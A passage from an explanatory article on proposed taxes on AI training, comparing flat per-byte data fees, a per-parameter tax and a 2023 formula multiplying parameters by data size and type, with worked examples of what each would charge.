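# Taxing large-scale AI training: fees per byte and formulas based on parameters, data size and data type

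## What would a tax on AI training be for, and what would it have to measure?

A tax on AI training is a proposed charge on making AI models, as distinct from selling or using them. The developer would owe it for putting data through a model, and the amount would depend on something countable, such as how much data went in or how many arithmetic operations the computers performed. The wider debate about taxing AI has mostly dealt with other taxes. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists levies on data centers, chips, data, company revenue and the replacement of workers, but none of its 34 headings names training. Laws already passed are even less like a training tax. Virginia lawmakers have approved a tax on the electricity that data centers use, which Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, take to be the first of its kind in the US.

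### What happens in a training run

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed pattern for multiplying and adding them. Before training, the parameters are random and the output is gibberish. During training, software feeds data through the model piece by piece. For a language model, it hides the next word, measures how far off the model's prediction is, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, the predictions become good. Training works much the same way for models of X-ray images or DNA sequences.

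The amount of training data is measured in bytes or tokens. A byte is the ordinary unit of computer storage, about one letter of English text. A token is the unit into which software cuts text before the model processes it, often a word or part of one, and is roughly four bytes in English. Faivre and Cen put the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at about 240 billion unique tokens, which would be about one terabyte (a trillion bytes). They give 15 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes, for Meta's Llama 3, released four years later.

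Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication. In its guidelines for developers under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) gives a rule of thumb for it:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the model takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working backward to calculate the corrections takes about four more operations. The rule holds for large dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, but it overstates the work for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on each token.

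One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Six times 3.8 billion times 3.3 trillion is about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another example has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the smaller model took about 70 percent more computing. The token count, D, also includes a token again each time it goes through the model. A third example has a dataset of 61 billion tokens, which the developer ran through the model 164 times, so the Commission enters it as 10 trillion. "The size of the dataset" and "the data used in training" can therefore differ by a factor of 164, and a tax law would have to specify which one applies.

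EU law already uses training compute to decide which rules apply to an AI model, though nobody pays tax on it. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or images. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains that above 10²⁵ operations, the AI Act presumes that the model may pose systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. The paper recommends using such thresholds to identify the ten or twenty most advanced models. Models like these come from frontier-scale training runs, which are about as large as the largest of their time.

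### The parts of a tax

The tax base is the quantity the authority measures, and the rate is the amount it charges per unit. For petrol, the base is litres or gallons. A rate can also be a percentage of a price, as with sales tax, but that works poorly for AI training because a developer that trains its own model on its own machines sells nothing at that point and buys no computing. Faivre and Cen likewise argue that only a per-unit charge reaches a firm that runs its own data centers.

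A threshold is the level of the tax base below which no tax is due. When a training run crosses it, the law can either treat the threshold as an allowance and tax only the amount above it, or tax the whole run. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and the rate is one dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP. For a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer owes $1 million under the first approach and $11 million under the second. The second approach gives developers a strong reason to stop just short of the threshold.

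A tax on AI training would be an excise, which is a tax on one particular good, input or activity, such as tobacco or petrol, rather than a broad tax like income tax or value-added tax. An excise lets a government target a specific activity, but the government has to define that activity, and it isn't always clear what should count as training. Most companies that build products on someone else's model train it a little further to suit their purpose. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on every form of training could push those companies to use models without making useful adjustments.

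A Pigouvian tax makes people bear the costs their activity puts on others. It is named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who described the problem in 1920. *Defining the goal of a data tax* (Parsons, 2025) uses the standard example of a polluting factory. Suppose a training run costs its developer $100 million, would earn $130 million, and is expected to do $50 million of harm to other people. Without a tax, the developer goes ahead and gains $30 million, while society as a whole, including the developer, loses $20 million. A $50 million tax would make the run unprofitable. A run with the same costs and expected harm that would earn $200 million would still go ahead, and on Pigou's reasoning it should.

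### Three purposes

Some people want the tax to slow the largest training runs. They worry that frontier-scale runs expose the public to dangers that developers have no financial reason to consider. Faivre and Cen name loss of control over AI systems and severe misuse, such as making biological weapons, and they admit that the probability and size of such harm are speculative. They also give a reason for taxing early in a model's life. A tax on use can track harms that grow with use, such as electricity demand, but if the harm comes from a dangerous model being available at all, a tax on later use comes after the damage.

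A second purpose is to raise revenue. About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor, Ramzanali notes, so an economy that replaces workers with AI could grow while its tax receipts shrink. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would put an excise on the tokens that AI systems process and spend the proceeds on housing construction, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly. Faivre and Cen have a more modest goal. They would like the industry to pay for its own supervision, and point out that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office for AI standards and testing, was due to receive up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. At the invented rate above, and with no allowance, the tax on a single run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover that.

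The third purpose is compensation. AI companies train on text and images that are free to read on the internet, and Equitable Growth's *Tackling AI, taxation, and the fair distribution of AI’s benefits* objects that the owners of this material are not properly paid. A tax could collect money on the public's behalf without tracing which works went into which model or waiting for the courts to settle what copyright law allows. Faivre and Cen suggest counting the training samples that are not synthetic (not generated by an AI system), with relief for developers that already pay creators. However, the money would go to the treasury, and writers and artists would receive none of it unless the law set it aside for them. A tax for this purpose also differs from most older "data taxes", which targeted companies such as Google that collect personal information to sell advertising.

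### Why one tax cannot do all three well

Supporters often want several of these at once. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, describes advocates who call for a tax on computing power both to slow AI and to protect government revenue.

Suppose ten developers each plan one frontier-scale run. A tax of $20 million a run deters nobody and raises $200 million. At $200 million a run, six developers cancel and the other four pay $800 million in total. At $2 billion a run, all ten cancel and the tax raises nothing. A finance minister would choose the second rate to raise the most money. Someone who thought these runs too dangerous to allow would choose the third and consider the lack of revenue a success. Avi-Yonah (2025) writes in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* that "the ideal regulatory tax raises zero revenue."

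Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, conclude that slowing AI and raising revenue pull in opposite directions. That seems a little too strong. In the example, raising the tax from the first rate to the second both stops more runs and collects more money, and the two aims conflict only at higher rates. Excises on petrol and cigarettes fall in that middle range, and they raise money year after year because people keep driving and smoking. But a government has to know which aim takes priority when the two conflict, because that affects how it drafts the law. A white paper by Senator Ron Wyden (2026) proposes an excise on data centers to supply "a consistent revenue stream" and promises in the same passage that data center development will not end. That promise is sensible in a plan to raise revenue, but would make no sense in a plan to halt construction.

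The purpose of the tax determines what it should measure, as well as its rate. A government that wants revenue needs a stable base, such as profits or sales. Training compute is a doubtful choice because, as Gordon and Patel observe, the base shrinks whenever developers learn to train more efficiently. A tax meant as compensation should measure how much of other people's work the developer used. On this view, two companies that train on the same library owe its authors the same amount, even if one model has a hundred times as many parameters, and text written by another AI system should be exempt. A tax meant to slow dangerous training could not exempt that text, because training on it does not make a powerful model safer. This tax needs a base that grows with the danger and that developers can reduce only by doing less dangerous training.

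### Four tests for a tax base

A 2023 proposal included a tax formula based on parameters, data size and data type, meant chiefly to slow the development of the most capable models, with revenue as a secondary benefit. The formula and its alternatives should therefore be judged by how well they would slow that development, and a tax base suited to this purpose has to pass four tests.

The danger of a training run can't be measured directly, so any tax base is a proxy for it. If the proxy is poor, the tax will charge almost nothing for some risky runs and fall on others that threaten nobody.

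The tax authority has to be able to measure what it taxes from records that an outsider could check. Software routinely counts tokens, but developers split text in different ways, so the same book can yield different totals. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, a sceptic doubts that anyone can say what one token is, which overstates this problem.

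A good tax base is hard to avoid. If a developer pays less because it trained a less dangerous model, the tax has served its purpose. But the base should make it difficult to pay less by renaming the work, splitting it up or moving it to another country.

Another test is whether the tax spares harmless work. Hospitals and geneticists use very large datasets too, and a tax that made their research expensive would do harm without improving safety. This test conflicts with the last one, because every exemption needs a boundary, and Faivre and Cen expect firms to relabel or slightly redesign their systems to qualify.

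Erben and colleagues defend training compute as a measure for regulation, partly for reasons that match these tests: it rises with a model's capabilities, developers can estimate it in advance, and outsiders can verify it. They add that it rises with cost, so rules based on it fall on the richest developers. They also report that the link between compute and capability has weakened, which bears on the first test.

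The main candidates are these:

- Bytes of data: a flat byte fee charges a fixed sum for every byte, whatever the data is for.
- Parameters and data together: the product formula multiplies a model's parameters by its bytes of training data and by a rate for the type of data, then subtracts an allowance.
- Training compute: a compute tax charges for the arithmetic operations that the training run takes.
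- Use or income: a token tax charges for the tokens that a finished model processes for its users, and other taxes take a share of the developer's revenue or profits.

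## How would a flat fee per byte work, and whom would it charge?

The flat fee per byte is the simplest of the candidate taxes. Early versions date from the mid-1990s and were meant to raise money from internet traffic.

### The bit tax of the 1990s

The idea first attracted attention as the "bit tax", which Cordell (1996) proposed in *New Taxes for a New Economy* as a way to share the wealth that computer networks create. Cordell, who advised Canada's Department of Industry on information technology, expected "jobless growth", in which automation would raise output while taking over service jobs, and people without jobs would pay no income tax. Some gains, such as the time a cash machine saves a bank's customers, would never appear in anyone's accounts and so could not be taxed. Cordell therefore wanted to tax network traffic. Road taxes depend on a truck's weight or fuel use, not the value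 of its cargo, and the bit tax would likewise charge the same for every bit (an eighth of a byte), whether it belonged to an email or a currency trade.

Cordell suggested, for the sake of argument, a rate of one millionth of a cent per bit, which comes to $80 per gigabyte. Phone, satellite and cable companies would collect the tax. They would meter long-distance lines, charge leased lines by capacity and estimate local traffic from regional averages, so no individual's bill would depend on their own use.

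In Europe, the economist Luc Soete chaired an expert group that asked the European Commission to study the tax. Soete and Kamp (1996), in *The "Bit Tax"*, defended the request after a hostile reception. They argued that governments were failing to tax business as it moved online. For example, people paid tax on the postage when they mailed a document but almost none when they emailed it. Soete and Kamp wanted meters on communication equipment, like electricity meters, so that users would pay for their own traffic.

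Soete and Kamp also calculated the tax due at Cordell's rate. Hewlett-Packard moved about 5 terabytes a month over its internal network and would have owed $4.8 million a year, less than 0.1 percent of its profits. Based on a traffic figure that one of its ministers had quoted, Belgium would have collected about $10 billion, or about 4 percent of its GDP. Nobody really knew what the tax would raise or who would end up paying it, so they called for research and not yet for a law. They already foresaw exemptions for hospitals and schools.

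Governments decided against a bit tax before the research on it was done. The OECD's *The Communications Revolution and Global Commerce* (1997), a statement by the tax committee of a group of mostly rich countries, recommended trying existing taxes first, because new ones would be unnecessary if those worked. The first guideline in the European Commission's *Electronic Commerce and Indirect Taxation* (1998), headed "No new taxes", calls for adapting value-added tax instead. The US Congress put a moratorium on new internet taxes the same year. In 1999 a United Nations agency proposed the bit tax again, and a resolution in the US Senate opposed it. Brauner (2024), in *Taxation of Information and the Data Revolution*, attributes the idea's defeat to doubts about whether it would work and fears that it would hold back innovation and growth.

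Hungary's government proposed a fee of 150 forints ($0.62) per gigabyte in 2014, according to DW's *Hungary's Orban scraps planned Internet tax*. Telecommunications companies would have paid it, but critics expected them to pass it on to their customers, as Euronews (2014) reported. Tens of thousands of people marched through Budapest, and the government dropped the plan after first offering to cap the charge at 700 forints a month. A customer would have reached that cap after less than 5 gigabytes and paid nothing for any further data, which is the reverse of what a tax on large-scale use needs. Other governments seeking money from internet companies turned to digital services taxes, which take a percentage of revenue. The Tax Foundation, a US research group, finds these on every continent.

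### Marian's data tax

Marian (2022), in *Taxing Data*, revived the idea for an economy built on personal data. Companies such as Google give services away and collect information in return, so there is no price to tax, and they can arrange their affairs so that their profits seem to arise in low-tax countries or nowhere at all. Marian's alternative rests on three principles:

- Volume is the tax base. The authority counts gigabytes of raw data and ignores what they are worth.
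- All uses count. Uploads and downloads are both taxable, whatever their purpose.
- The user of the data pays. That means whoever owns the machine or internet address that sends or receives it.

In Marian's example, New York State charges $1 per gigabyte of data. Google would owe the tax on all data it collected from internet addresses in the state or sent to them, regardless of what the data was about or where Google analyzed it. A person sending text messages would owe nothing, because Marian would exempt everyone below a high threshold of data volume. Above that threshold, the rate would rise gradually to avoid a sudden jump in tax.

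Other designs change what is taxed or who pays. Lucas-Mas and Junquera-Varela (2021), in *Tax Theory Applied to the Digital Economy*, propose a tax resembling a license fee on the international bandwidth that foreign digital companies use to reach a country's customers, so the tax would apply to the connection's capacity rather than the data sent through it. Avi-Yonah, Kim and Sam would tax only downloads by for-profit companies and exempt small businesses and individuals, according to a summary by the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington.

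### The case for counting bytes

Putting a price on data is nearly impossible. As Marian points out, one person's address is worth almost nothing until a company combines it with millions of others, and the same driving records are worth different amounts to Toyota and a road safety agency. Charging by the byte avoids this problem. Brauner prefers a different reform but calls data taxes "clearly superior" to income tax on technical grounds, because officials don't have to classify the data, value it or decide which country it comes from.

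Phone and internet companies already meter how many gigabytes each customer uses and charge extra when a customer exceeds a plan's limit. Marian reasons that a government could do the same. Brauner agrees about internet providers but expects private networks to be very difficult to meter.

Marian also argues that the tax adjusts itself, because new technologies use more data and so raise revenue without a new law each time. This advantage is smaller than it seems, because any legislature that had adopted Cordell's rate of $80 per gigabyte in 1996 would have had to cut it repeatedly. At that rate, streaming a three-gigabyte film today would incur $240 in tax.

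Critics in the 1990s objected that charging the same for all data made no sense because some data is far more valuable than other data. Marian replies that this is why a government should stop trying to value data and count its volume instead. That is a reasonable answer for a tax meant to raise revenue, since it will still raise money even though some taxpayers will pay too much and others too little.

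A flat fee per byte is poorly suited to slowing dangerous AI training, but none of these taxes had that purpose. Cordell wanted money to redistribute. Marian also wants revenue, and hopes to curb the collection of personal data and the power of the companies that hold it. Soete and Kamp found little harm in data traffic apart from congestion and junk messages, and thought it did some good by replacing travel.

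### What an AI developer would pay

As it stands, Marian's tax would barely affect training, because it falls on data moving over the internet. A developer that downloaded 45 terabytes of web pages would pay for the download. Training then happens inside a data center, where the text travels from storage to the chips over the developer's own network, so the developer would owe nothing more however many times it trained on the text or however large the model was. Text that another AI model had written in the same building would not be taxed either. A streaming service would owe as much as the developer for every 15,000 customers who watched a three-gigabyte film, because that would also move 45 terabytes.

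To tax training, the law would have to charge for every byte that goes into a computation instead of every byte sent over a network. The 2023 proposal attributes 45 terabytes of text to GPT-3, far more than the terabyte or so that its token count implies. At Marian's $1 per gigabyte, the tax on 45 terabytes would be $45,000, less than 1 percent of the roughly $5 million that the proposal estimates the training run cost. At Cordell's rate, it would be $3.6 million, or about 70 percent of that cost. But the tax on Llama 3's 60 terabytes at the same rate would be only $4.8 million, which a developer spending $100 million on a training run could absorb.

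A government that wanted to stop such runs would need a much higher rate. To charge the GPT-3 run $1 billion, the sum in the 2023 proposal's example, it would have to set the fee at about $22,000 per gigabyte ($1 billion divided by 45,000 gigabytes). Everyone else who processes data would pay that rate too.

| Use of data | Volume | Bill at $1 per gigabyte | Bill at $22,000 per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
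| Skin-cancer image set | 7.2 gigabytes | $7.20 | about $160,000 |
| Raw DNA data from one patient | 100 gigabytes | $100 | about $2.2 million |
| Training GPT-3 | 45 terabytes | $45,000 | about $1 billion |
| Counting words in the same text | 45 terabytes | $45,000 | about $1 billion |
| Scientific archive | 1 petabyte (1,000 terabytes) | $1 million | about $22 billion |

A flat fee per byte would charge a linguist counting words as much as the developer of GPT-3 if both processed the same text. Suppose the linguist wants to find the most common words in English by running a program that counts the words on every page of the internet. At 500 megabytes a second, a single computer would get through 45 terabytes in about 25 hours. The result would be a list of words and their counts, which could not help anyone do anything dangerous.

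A flat fee per byte would be high for medical imaging because images take up so much space. A photograph of a few megabytes has as many bytes as the text of several novels. The skin-cancer project in the table trained a model with 800,000 parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3, and a $160,000 tax could easily end a project of that size. A formula that also counted parameters would charge the same project less than a dollar.

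In genomics, the tax would depend heavily on whether researchers used finished genome sequences or the raw data from sequencing machines. A human genome is about three billion letters long, so at one byte per letter it fills about three gigabytes. Sequencing machines read each stretch dozens of times and record how reliable each reading is, which can bring the raw data to around 100 gigabytes. At $22,000 per gigabyte, the tax on one patient's data would be about $67,000 for the finished sequence and $2.2 million for the raw data. The tax on a study that used raw data from a thousand patients would be more than twice the tax on GPT-3.

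Text, by contrast, conveys a lot of meaning in few bytes, and language models train mostly on text. A flat fee per byte would therefore charge least for the kind of data used to train the models that worry people most.

### Why no single rate works

A different rate would not solve this. The tax due, T, is the rate, r, multiplied by the bytes of data, B:

T = r × B

If two projects pay the same rate, the ratio of their bills is

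T₁ / T₂ = (r × B₁) / (r × B₂) = B₁ / B₂

A petabyte archive has about 22 times as much data as the 45 terabytes attributed to GPT-3, so it would owe about 22 times as much whatever the rate. If the archive owed only $10,000, OpenAI would owe $450 for GPT-3. A rate high enough to make OpenAI reconsider would already have forced the archive to close.

A flat fee per byte fails because some harmless work uses as much data as a frontier-scale run, or more. No single rate can deter the run without charging that work at least as much. The skin-cancer project alone would not be a reason to reject the fee, because its bill would be 6,250 times smaller than GPT-3's whatever the rate. A fee that doubled the cost of the $5 million GPT-3 run would charge the project only $800.

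Marian discusses a similar weakness in Pigouvian taxes, using guns as an example. Suppose 100 million guns cause $1 billion of harm a year, most of it done by a few criminals. A tax equal to the average harm would be $10 per gun, which is too little to deter criminals but would also be charged to every other owner. Marian thinks a data tax avoids this problem because it would exempt light users and fall only on companies whose business depends on data, which are the companies that cause the harm. That may be true of harm to privacy. But in AI training, the harm per byte varies at least as much as the harm per gun, and the heaviest users of data include observatories and hospitals.

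The fee also does not depend on the size of the model. A developer could train a model with ten times as many parameters on the same 45 terabytes and owe the same fee, although the larger model would probably be more capable.

### Could exemptions rescue the fee?

An exemption for light users would help small projects. Al-Raqqad, Ellison and Jamshidi, who propose a graded tax on data transfers, would leave the first 5,000 to 10,000 gigabytes a month untaxed so that ordinary internet users pay nothing. The raw DNA data of 50 patients would fit under that limit, and the skin-cancer images would fit hundreds of times over. But GPT-3's developer could also avoid the tax by spreading the transfer of its 45 terabytes over five months at the higher limit, or nine at the lower one.

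A limit on the whole project would stop that trick, but it would widen the gap between GPT-3's bill and the archive's. With the first 40 terabytes free, GPT-3 would pay for 5 terabytes and the archive for 960, so the archive's bill would be 192 times as large instead of 22. An exemption large enough to cover the archive would also cover GPT-3 and Llama 3. Marian's gradually rising rates have the same problem, because the archive owes at least as much as the training run under any schedule in which more data never means a smaller bill.

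The alternative is to exempt certain payers rather than a certain quantity of data. If non-profits paid nothing, most university archives, many hospitals and the linguist would be exempt. Drug companies that study genomes and firms that make software for reading X-rays would still pay. The exemption would also cover some AI developers. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and trained the first of its GPT models before it set up a for-profit arm. A company could also pay a university to train a model for it, and the authority would have to work out whose project it really was.

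The law could instead tax data only when someone uses it to train a model. That would exempt the archive if it only stored and searched its data, but not the genome study or the skin-cancer project if they trained models. The word count is a borderline case because a table of word frequencies is a very crude language model. A program can use it to guess the next word by always choosing the most common one. Nobody would want to tax a model that small, but a law that exempts small models has to measure the model as well as the data.

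## How does a formula combining parameters, data size and data type work?

A flat fee per byte ignores the size of the model. The tax lawyer Andrew Leahey has proposed a tax that depends on the number of parameters but ignores the data.

### A tax on parameters alone

Leahey first suggested the tax in Bloomberg Law's *We Need a ChatGPT Tax to Compensate Society for AI's Blunders* (2023), with a story about a builder who makes a shed from trees felled in the town park. The builder has earned payment for the work, but part of the shed's price is for lumber that belonged to the town. AI developers likewise build their models from other people's writing, and Leahey wanted a tax to recover some of that value for the public.

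Leahey's *Alaska Is a Model for Taxing AI as an Extracted Natural Resource* (Bloomberg Tax, 2024) compares an AI tax to a severance tax, a charge on extracting natural resources. Alaska puts oil money into a fund that pays every resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,702 in 2024. In Leahey's comparison, human knowledge is the oil and parameters are the barrels, so each parameter stands for a little knowledge the developer has extracted. The revenue would go into a national fund.

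The rate would start at millionths or billionths of a cent per parameter to avoid stifling innovation. Leahey expects tens or hundreds of millions of dollars from each large model, but this is an arithmetic mistake. A model with a trillion parameters would owe $10,000 at a millionth of a cent per parameter, and $10 at a billionth. Raising $10 million from it would require a rate of a thousandth of a cent.

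A higher rate would solve the revenue problem, but parameters would still not measure extraction the way barrels of oil do. The number of barrels rises as a company pumps, whereas a developer usually chooses the number of parameters before training starts, when they are all random and the model has extracted nothing. That number stays the same during training, so a developer could train on ten times as much text and owe the same tax.

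Parameter counts can also rank models in the wrong order. *FLM-101B* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 101 billion parameters, trained on about 310 billion tokens for $100,000. The paper compares it with a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens. Llama 2 took about four times as much computing and averaged 59 percent on four standard tests, against 44 percent for FLM-101B. Under a parameter tax, FLM-101B would owe nearly eight times as much as Llama 2. The tax would also have missed much of the industry's growth, because by Faivre and Cen's figures, the number of training tokens rose about 60-fold from GPT-3 to Llama 3.

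The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, also treats AI as a public resource and cites Alaska's fund, but it does not count parameters. The government would take half the shares of companies that receive more than $200 million a year from AI. Among companies that develop or sell models, the bill covers those whose models took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. Officials would adjust that threshold every year.

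### The product formula

The 2023 proposal that multiplies parameters by data came from Joshua Sammet and William Wale, who wrote it for a hackathon organized by Apart Research, an AI safety group. Sammet and Wale wanted to slow progress toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking, without harming medical or scientific work that uses a lot of data. Their formula has two parts:

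Tax = Φ(P, D_f) − Φ(P, D_i)

Φ(P, D) = max[f₁(P) × f₂(D) × γ − A, 0]

The symbols mean the following:

- P is the number of parameters in the finished model.
- D_i is the number of bytes of data the model had trained on before the present run. It is zero for a model trained from scratch.
- D_f is the number of bytes the model has trained on by the end of the run.
- f₁ and f₂ are functions that set how fast the tax rises with parameters and data. Sammet and Wale make both linear, f(x) = x, so that twice the data means twice the fee, though they also consider convex functions, which rise faster and faster.
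- γ (gamma) is the type rate, the price of one parameter-byte for a given type of data, such as text or images.
- A is the allowance. Sammet and Wale call it the "cap", although it is a sum that the authority subtracts and does not limit the tax.
- max[…, 0] means the larger of the two values, so a model whose fee is smaller than the allowance owes zero instead of a negative amount.
- Φ (phi) is the total fee for a model that has reached a certain size and trained on a certain amount of data.

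The tax on a training run is Φ(P, D_f), what the model would owe for all its training, minus Φ(P, D_i), a credit for the training it had before the run. For a model trained from scratch, the credit is zero, and with linear functions the tax is P × D × γ − A, or zero if that is negative.

Multiplying the number of parameters by the data size solves the main problem with the flat fee. If either the model or the dataset is small enough, the tax is small too, and a scientific archive that holds a petabyte of data but trains no model owes nothing.

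Sammet and Wale define P as the number of parameters in the final model, but elsewhere they describe it as the number that training updates. These numbers can differ greatly. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes a model with 119 billion parameters. In its last stage of training, Shravan kept more than 100 billion of them fixed and trained 2.26 billion add-on parameters instead. Counting all the parameters is safer, because a tax on updated parameters would leave out most of that model's parameters, even though the fixed ones still contribute to its output.

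### The worked example

Sammet and Wale choose the tax first and derive the rate from it. They decide that ChatGPT should owe $1 billion, or 200 times their estimate of what its training cost. For its size they use the figures for GPT-3, 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text, and they set the allowance to zero:

175 × 10⁹ parameters × 45 × 10¹² bytes = 7.875 × 10²⁴ parameter-bytes

γ = $10⁹ / (7.875 × 10²⁴) ≈ $1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶ per parameter-byte

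They give this rate in dollars "per byte", which can't be right, because all 45 terabytes would then cost about half a cent. The rate is a price per parameter-byte, and one byte passing through a model with 175 billion parameters counts as 175 billion parameter-bytes.

They then apply the rate to the skin-cancer model:

800,000 parameters × 7.2 × 10⁹ bytes × $1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶ ≈ $0.73

The flat fee that was $1 billion for GPT-3 was about $160,000 for this project, because it reflected only the 6,250-fold difference in data. GPT-3 also has about 219,000 times as many parameters. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 1.4 billion, so if the tax on GPT-3 were $1 billion under the combined formula, the tax on the skin-cancer model would be less than a dollar.

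The linguist who counts words on the internet would also owe little or no tax. Even if the tax authority treated the counts for a million different words as a million parameters, the bill for 45 terabytes would be about $5,700 instead of $1 billion, and a modest allowance would reduce it to zero.

The rate is much less reliable than the comparison because it depends on the 45-terabyte figure, which Sammet and Wale took from a blog post by Springboard, an online education company. If the authority counted only the roughly one terabyte implied by GPT-3's token count, the tax at this rate would be $22 million. Raising $1 billion would then require a rate 45 times higher, and the skin-cancer model would still owe only about $33.

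### What the allowance does

Suppose the allowance is $100 million, which covers about 7.9 × 10²³ parameter-bytes at the rate above. A model with 175 billion parameters would use this up after 4.5 terabytes of training data. One with a billion parameters could train on almost 800 terabytes, and the skin-cancer model on nearly a million. Developers therefore start paying sooner for larger models, and pay more for each further byte.

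With this allowance, the tax on GPT-3 would be $900 million. The government would have to raise the type rate by 10 percent to bring the tax back to $1 billion, and Sammet and Wale accept that adding an allowance means adjusting the rate.

### Training an existing model further

Developers usually retrain a model on newer or better data after the first run, and other companies adapt it to their own work. The formula charges each of them for what they add.

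If a company trains an existing model of GPT-3's size on a gigabyte of its own documents, the extra tax is about $22,000. The original developer has already used up the allowance, so the company owes tax from the first byte. For small adjustments, the tax is trivial. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *52B to 1T*, got their best chat version of a 53-billion-parameter model by training it on 30,000 examples. If the examples averaged two kilobytes each, a single pass through them would add about $400 in tax.

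The credit for earlier training also favors companies that already have large models. Without an allowance, OpenAI would owe $22 million for training GPT-3 on another terabyte, while a newcomer that built the same model from scratch on all 46 terabytes would owe $1.02 billion. Sammet and Wale concede that developers of existing models would have a strong advantage because the government couldn't tax past training, and suggest spending some of the revenue to narrow the gap.

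This works only if D_f means all the data so far, but Sammet and Wale's list of symbols defines it as the data of the present run alone. Under that definition, if GPT-3 trained on one more terabyte, the authority would calculate a fee of $22 million for that terabyte, subtract a credit of $1 billion for the first 45, and owe the developer a refund of $978 million. Sammet and Wale cannot have meant this, because elsewhere they insist that the authority must count data from earlier runs, so that developers can't avoid the tax by training a large model on a series of small datasets.

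Their warning is correct because of the allowance. If a developer divides GPT-3's training into ten equal stages of 4.5 terabytes, each stage is worth $100 million before the allowance. The allowance is also $100 million, so it reduces the value of each stage to zero.

| Stage | Data so far | Total fee before allowance | Tax on the stage if earlier data counts | Tax on the stage if assessed alone |
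|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 terabytes | $100 million | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | 9 terabytes | $200 million | $100 million | $0 |
| 3 | 13.5 terabytes | $300 million | $100 million | $0 |
| 4 to 9 | 18 to 40.5 terabytes | $400 million to $900 million | $100 million each | $0 |
| 10 | 45 terabytes | $1 billion | $100 million | $0 |
| All ten | 45 terabytes | $1 billion | $900 million | $0 |

If the authority assesses each stage alone, it subtracts the allowance ten times and collects nothing. If it counts the earlier data, it subtracts the allowance once and collects $900 million, the same as for a single run. The number of stages makes no difference, because the total at the end of one stage becomes the credit for the next, and everything in between cancels:

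[Φ(D₁) − Φ(0)] + [Φ(D₂) − Φ(D₁)] + … + [Φ(D₁₀) − Φ(D₉)] = Φ(D₁₀)

This holds for any choice of f₁ and f₂, provided that the number of parameters, the type rate and the allowance stay the same.

Sammet and Wale claim a further advantage for linear functions. They reduce the tax to Φ(P, ΔD), where ΔD is the new data, and conclude that the authority could work out the exact tax from the new data alone. Without an allowance they are right, since P × D_f × γ − P × D_i × γ is just P × ΔD × γ. With an allowance the history matters. For a model of GPT-3's size, the next 4.5 terabytes would cost:

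- nothing if the model had never trained before
- $50 million if it had already trained on 2.25 terabytes, which uses up half the allowance
- $100 million if it had already trained on 4.5 terabytes or more

Once the allowance is used up, the tax depends only on the new data. The authority still has to know that the allowance is used up, and even then Φ(P, ΔD) gives the wrong tax because it subtracts the allowance again.

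### When the model grows between stages

The number of parameters can also grow during training. Developers can train a small model and then build a larger one from it, for example by copying its layers or adding new parameters around the old ones. The larger model keeps much of what the small one learned, and the early training takes less compute because it runs on fewer parameters.

The formula has only one P, so it isn't clear how to treat such a model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 10 terabytes, enlarges it to 100 billion, and trains it on 1 terabyte more. There is no allowance. The enlarged model's total fee, for 100 billion parameters and 11 terabytes, is about $140 million. The tax on the last terabyte depends on the credit for the first ten:

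- If the authority works out the credit with 100 billion parameters, the credit is $127 million and the developer owes about $13 million.
- If it uses the 1 billion parameters the model had at the time, the credit is only $1.3 million and the developer owes about $138 million.

As written, the formula gives $13 million, because Sammet and Wale define P as the size of the final model and use it in both terms. However, they also give P a subscript for the state of the model in their list of symbols, which suggests that P might change.

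The $13 million bill matches the computing the developer did. The number of operations is roughly proportional to parameters times data, and in the last stage the developer trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 1 terabyte, which costs $13 million at this rate. The $138 million bill charges for the first 10 terabytes as if they had also gone through the large model, which would have taken about ten times as much computing as the developer used in both stages together.

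Li and colleagues explain the saving with a graph of a model's parameters over the course of training, in which the area under the line represents the amount of computation. A model that grows steadily from nothing to its full size needs half as much computation as one that has its full size throughout. FLM-101B saved more than half by training on 245 billion tokens with 16 billion parameters, on 40 billion tokens with 51 billion parameters, and on 27 billion tokens with the full 101 billion. This took 21.5 days instead of an estimated 76.7. If the authority charged for the parameters in use at each stage, the tax at four bytes per token would fall by about the same proportion as the training time, from $16 million for a model that had its full size from the start to about $4.4 million.

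The gap widens when a developer enlarges the model late and by a lot. Li and colleagues later trained Tele-FLM-1T, which grew to more than a trillion parameters:

| Stage | Parameters | Tokens | Tax on parameters in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 53 billion | 2,003 billion | $54 million |
| Second | 102 billion | 300 billion | $16 million |
| Third | 1,084 billion | 15.7 billion | $9 million |

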